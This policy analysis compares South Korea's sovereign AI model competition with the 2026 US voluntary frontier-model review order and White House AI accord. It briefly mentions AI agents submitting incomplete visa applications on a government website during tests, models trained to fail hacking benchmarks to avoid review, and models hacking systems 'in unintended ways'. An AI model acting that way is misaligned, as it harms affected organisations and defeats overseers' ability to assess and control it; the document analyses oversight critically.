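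A model built in Korea doesn't necessarily know more about Korea than a foreign one. 이 (2026) reports in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored lower than Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on a test of specialist knowledge in Korean. A government that wanted the best Korean-language service immediately might therefore do better to adapt a Chinese model, though it would gain less of the experience the project is meant to create.

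Politicians added an origin requirement for the A400M's engine without writing it into the request for proposals. The Korean ministry at least put its preference in writing, so companies could argue about what it meant. But it hasn't published how much it would give up for that preference, such as how much lower a score it would accept from a fully home-trained model.

### Why the highest-scoring model lost

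In the second round, Motif had the best index score of the four remaining teams but the lowest total score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported the index scores. The ministry released the totals after Motif objected, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026).

| Team | Intelligence index | Total evaluation score |
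|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only about four evaluation points. To overtake LG without improving anywhere else, Motif would have needed an index score of about 60. Ryu said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). SK Telecom got credit for large commercial deployments, and Upstage for building its model into the internet portal Daum. A small research company might not be able to match these advantages in six months.

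The ministry had a reasonable defence. It wanted a model that Korean companies and public offices would use, and it said the four teams had helped set the criteria. Motif's high score could instead have come from training its model to suit the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check for this, and Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

Several academics advised the ministry to rely less on any single benchmark in the third round. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using foreign indices as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the score. He warned that giving them more weight would steer Korea's national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. The ministry's 25 points were already within that range. He also wanted the ministry to judge usability by repeatable measurements, such as response delay and running cost, rather than by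 impressions (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Such measurements would have given Motif a clearer target and made its elimination easier to check.

### Safety as a small part of the score

The programme tested safety but doesn't appear to have set a minimum standard for it. In the first round, the National Information Society Agency's tests were worth ten points and included reliability and safety, which the agency assessed with Korea's AI Safety Institute. In the second round, the agency's tests were worth 15 points and covered seven areas: safety, reliability, mathematics, knowledge, long texts, Korean and following instructions.

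If the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100, and a team could have offset a zero in safety by scoring nine points higher on the intelligence index. The experts may have been stricter, and they rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management. Still, including safety in a total score is weaker than requiring it, because a good result elsewhere can offset a bad one. The ministry treated independence as a separate condition, and Naver was eliminated for failing it regardless of its total score.

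### A second programme with a different comparison

As of early December 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the competition. The ministry had expected to choose the final two by the end of the year but now plans to do so in February 2027. In October it was still discussing the criteria for the third round with the teams.

The government has planned a separate frontier programme, to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, more than 20 times the original project's announced support. Bae told the parliamentary audit that planning began in April because of Claude Mythos. He had first considered giving the work to the competition's two winners, but increasing the number of processors from about 1,000 to more than 10,000 could have looked like favouritism, so the ministry will invite new bids (이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*).

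Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to compete equally with America's richest developers. He thought the new programme, with about 5 trillion won of public money and similar private investment, could aim to come close to China's best models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). For the older project, Bae now speaks of approaching the open-weight models used worldwide. Neither official has announced a percentage below 95, but measuring against Chinese or open-weight models instead of the world's best can relax a relative target just as much as lowering the percentage.

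By LG's own measurements, its K-EXAONE 2.5 model would have met a 95 per cent target against the Chinese model GLM 5.3 on one test and missed it on another. LG released the model in November and says it performs more than 70 per cent better across 24 tests than its July model. On a test of automated office work, LG reported a score of 74.6, against 71.6 for GLM, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). On a software test, it scored 59.2 to GLM's 64.0, or about 92 per cent of GLM's score.

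Critics question whether Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists (reported in Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that many industries need cheaper, faster or more specialised models. His answer is convincing for tasks a smaller model can do well, but serving those industries is a different goal from reaching 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models.

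Korean models will soon be tested more practically in AI for Everyone, a public service due to launch on 15 December. Each of the three groups building it must use its own Korean-trained models for at least half of its model use and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30 per cent, leaving at most 20 per cent for foreign models, which receive no state funding. ITHome reports that the government claimed the service performed 90 per cent as well as paid foreign ones. Korean models' low scores on the intelligence index don't disprove this, because the index tests individual models and the service can also use foreign ones. But outsiders can't check the claim until the government discloses which foreign services it compared, which tests it used, and how much of the work foreign models did.

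## Voluntary federal review and the White House accord of 2026

When the US government asked developers for safety measures in 2026, it lacked the kind of power that let South Korea's ministry eliminate a team for breaking its rules. In June, President Trump invited developers to let officials examine their most capable models early. In September, he and six companies signed a one-page agreement that included promises about internal controls and outside audits. No law requires companies to join the agreement or submit models for early review.

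### From 90 days to 30

The government was already testing some models. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) attributed the June order to worry about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

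An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Technology companies wanted 14 days, according to CGTN. Trump was due to sign a version in front of industry executives on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order* recounts. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, much closer to the companies' figure than to the draft's. Defense One reported the signing under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Nobody had agreed to the 90 days, so the shorter period came from bargaining over a first version, not from relaxing an agreed limit.

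### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets only the threshold or also rules on each model.

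Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's cyber skills. A model that could help experts build a new biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks both cover the biological risk.

Trump invites developers to ask whether a model is covered, to give the government access to it if it is, and to help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The access lasts "up to 30 days", so a developer could offer a single day and still meet the terms. This period comes before release to the other trusted partners, though *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) and much of the press describe it as a review before public release. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before the public, officials could have it two months before the public.

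The order sets a threshold for which models enter the review, but it doesn't specify what officials should look for or what result would count against release. The rest of the order suggests that the main purpose is to give defenders a head start. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access can help defenders even if nobody judges the model against a standard, but without one the review gives no assurance that the model's own safeguards work.

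### If a developer declines

The order attaches no consequence to refusing. It expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government used another of its powers that same month, putting Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. This effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both companies may have cooperated willingly, but they had also just seen the government restrict a competitor's models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes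 the order as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the detailed framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to set out, among other things, how officials would protect a developer's secrets while they had its model. Trump's order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. The White House kept the framework private anyway, and the official said the White House had no duty to share unclassified material with everyone.

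Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies that came to the White House on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, though smaller AI labs were unhappy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

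It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer could train a model on published hacking tests, or train it to fail them and stay below the threshold. But the rules on confidentiality and access would be just as useful if they were public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also warned that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. A small developer that never saw the draft may have to ask the government whether the order applies to it.

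### Calls for a slower pace

By September some developers were asking for more than the government was. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, added pressure from inside the industry.

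An embedded evaluator can watch a training run as it happens and question the staff responsible, while an ordinary auditor is more likely to see what the company has prepared. But a pledge to embed evaluators leaves the terms of access to be negotiated later, and researchers found the terms of OpenAI's November agreements disappointing.

A company can ask for binding rules and keep building without hypocrisy, because it would lose ground to the others if it slowed down alone. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports, however, that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that work as a "moat" against competitors. He has a point about costs, because OpenAI can pay for resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. But that is a better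 reason to exempt small developers than to leave the largest ones alone.

Trump refused to slow development. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### The four steps of the accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord's name, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. Trump ordered officials the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

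The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The table applies the five parts of a requirement to each of the accord's four steps.

| Step | Property | Measure | Level | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and they don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways" | None | None for monitoring; zero for unintended access, if read literally | Reports to the board committee | The company fixes the problem |
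| Internal team | A team ensures that controls, monitoring and detection work | None | "As intended" | Reports to the board committee | The company fixes the problem |
| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls | None | "As intended" | Reports to the board committee | The company fixes the problem |
| Board committee | Independent directors oversee the teams and auditors | None | None | None | None |

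The promise that models will not hack is the strictest in the document. A single break-in would violate its literal wording. But the signatories didn't agree on how to look for break-ins, and a company that monitors less will find fewer of them.

The phrase "operating as intended" weakens the audit in a similar way, because each company decides what it intends. OpenAI, for instance, aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If another signatory designed its system to send alerts within a day, and it did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the system was operating as intended.

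Listed companies use a similar chain of internal controls, outside auditors and board committees for their accounts, and there are good reasons to copy it. But financial auditors check accounts against published standards, while the AI companies agreed only to meet and establish standards later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The quoted steps also send every report to the company's own board, and none of them provides for publishing it or giving the government a copy.

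A signatory faces no penalty even if it ignores the accord entirely. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies said they would carry out the steps even if not required to. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should have. At its first meeting it asked the president's science and technology advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge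 Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the meeting had also agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord.

Clayton has used firmer language than the document he oversees. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the public wants to know that the government is "requiring" AI companies to address any harm they cause. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. Clayton's group is considering making incident reports mandatory and is studying whether existing liability laws apply to such cases. Ferguson is one of the group's vice chairs, and his commission, the FTC, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that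 breaks its public promises under the accord might therefore have to answer to the FTC, though under consumer protection law rather than the accord itself.

### Why the terms might be better left voluntary

Voluntary terms are quick to put in place. Officials were working with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 within weeks of the June order, whereas the assessment framework that Congress required from the Pentagon in the 2026 defence act may not arrive until June 2027. A statute would also be harder to amend than voluntary terms when a test stops being useful, as has happened repeatedly with cyber tests.

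Competition with China also matters. Klare quotes a former Pentagon official, Michael Sulmeyer, who thinks Beijing may be closer to its own version of Mythos than many American policymakers hope. If so, American companies could lose part of a short lead during a long compulsory review. Defenders would also need early access more urgently, and they would not get it from a developer that declines to take part.

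Clayton also wants companies' conversations with the government to be "candid and comprehensive" without "holding people back". People report mistakes more readily when they don't expect a penalty, and officials can't learn about an incident inside a private laboratory unless someone tells them. However, the FTC's investigation discourages this candour. Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents, so a cautious company lawyer may already be advising staff to write less down.

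### Why they might not be enough

Developers that already test their models and have reputations to protect are the most likely to volunteer. Those other than the six signatories have made no commitments under the accord, including Microsoft, which attended the August meeting on federal review. Each signatory defines its own controls, so a company that pays for strict ones can't tell whether its rivals have done the same, a problem Amodei and OpenAI had asked the government to solve.

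The export controls on Anthropic's models also weaken the claim that the June arrangement is gentler than regulation. A licensing law would give developers published conditions and a way to appeal. Under the June arrangement, the threshold for review is classified, the framework is unpublished, and officials can still restrict a model using other powers. Trump avoided the word "licence", but developers may feel much the same pressure to comply while knowing less about what officials require.

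Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports on proposals from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations. One option, between the accord and a statute, is a self-regulatory organisation that would set safety and security standards for the industry. It could supply the measures and levels that the accord lacks, but it would be useful only if it could also discipline its members. Otherwise the companies would have a common standard but still no reason to fear missing it.

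### What the signatories had done by December

Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House announced deadlines for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Sputnik report them as follows.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
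| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They also show how little the signatories had jointly completed in the two months since they signed. The December deadline requires only a plan for the controls, which are the most important of the four steps. Individual companies may be further ahead. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators could count towards the audit if they give the evaluators enough access to judge the controls.

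The sequence is also awkward, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before anyone has tested the new controls. Clayton's recommendations are due on about 1 February, if the 120 days began when Trump announced the group. He will probably have to advise on whether voluntary terms are enough before any audit under the accord has finished.
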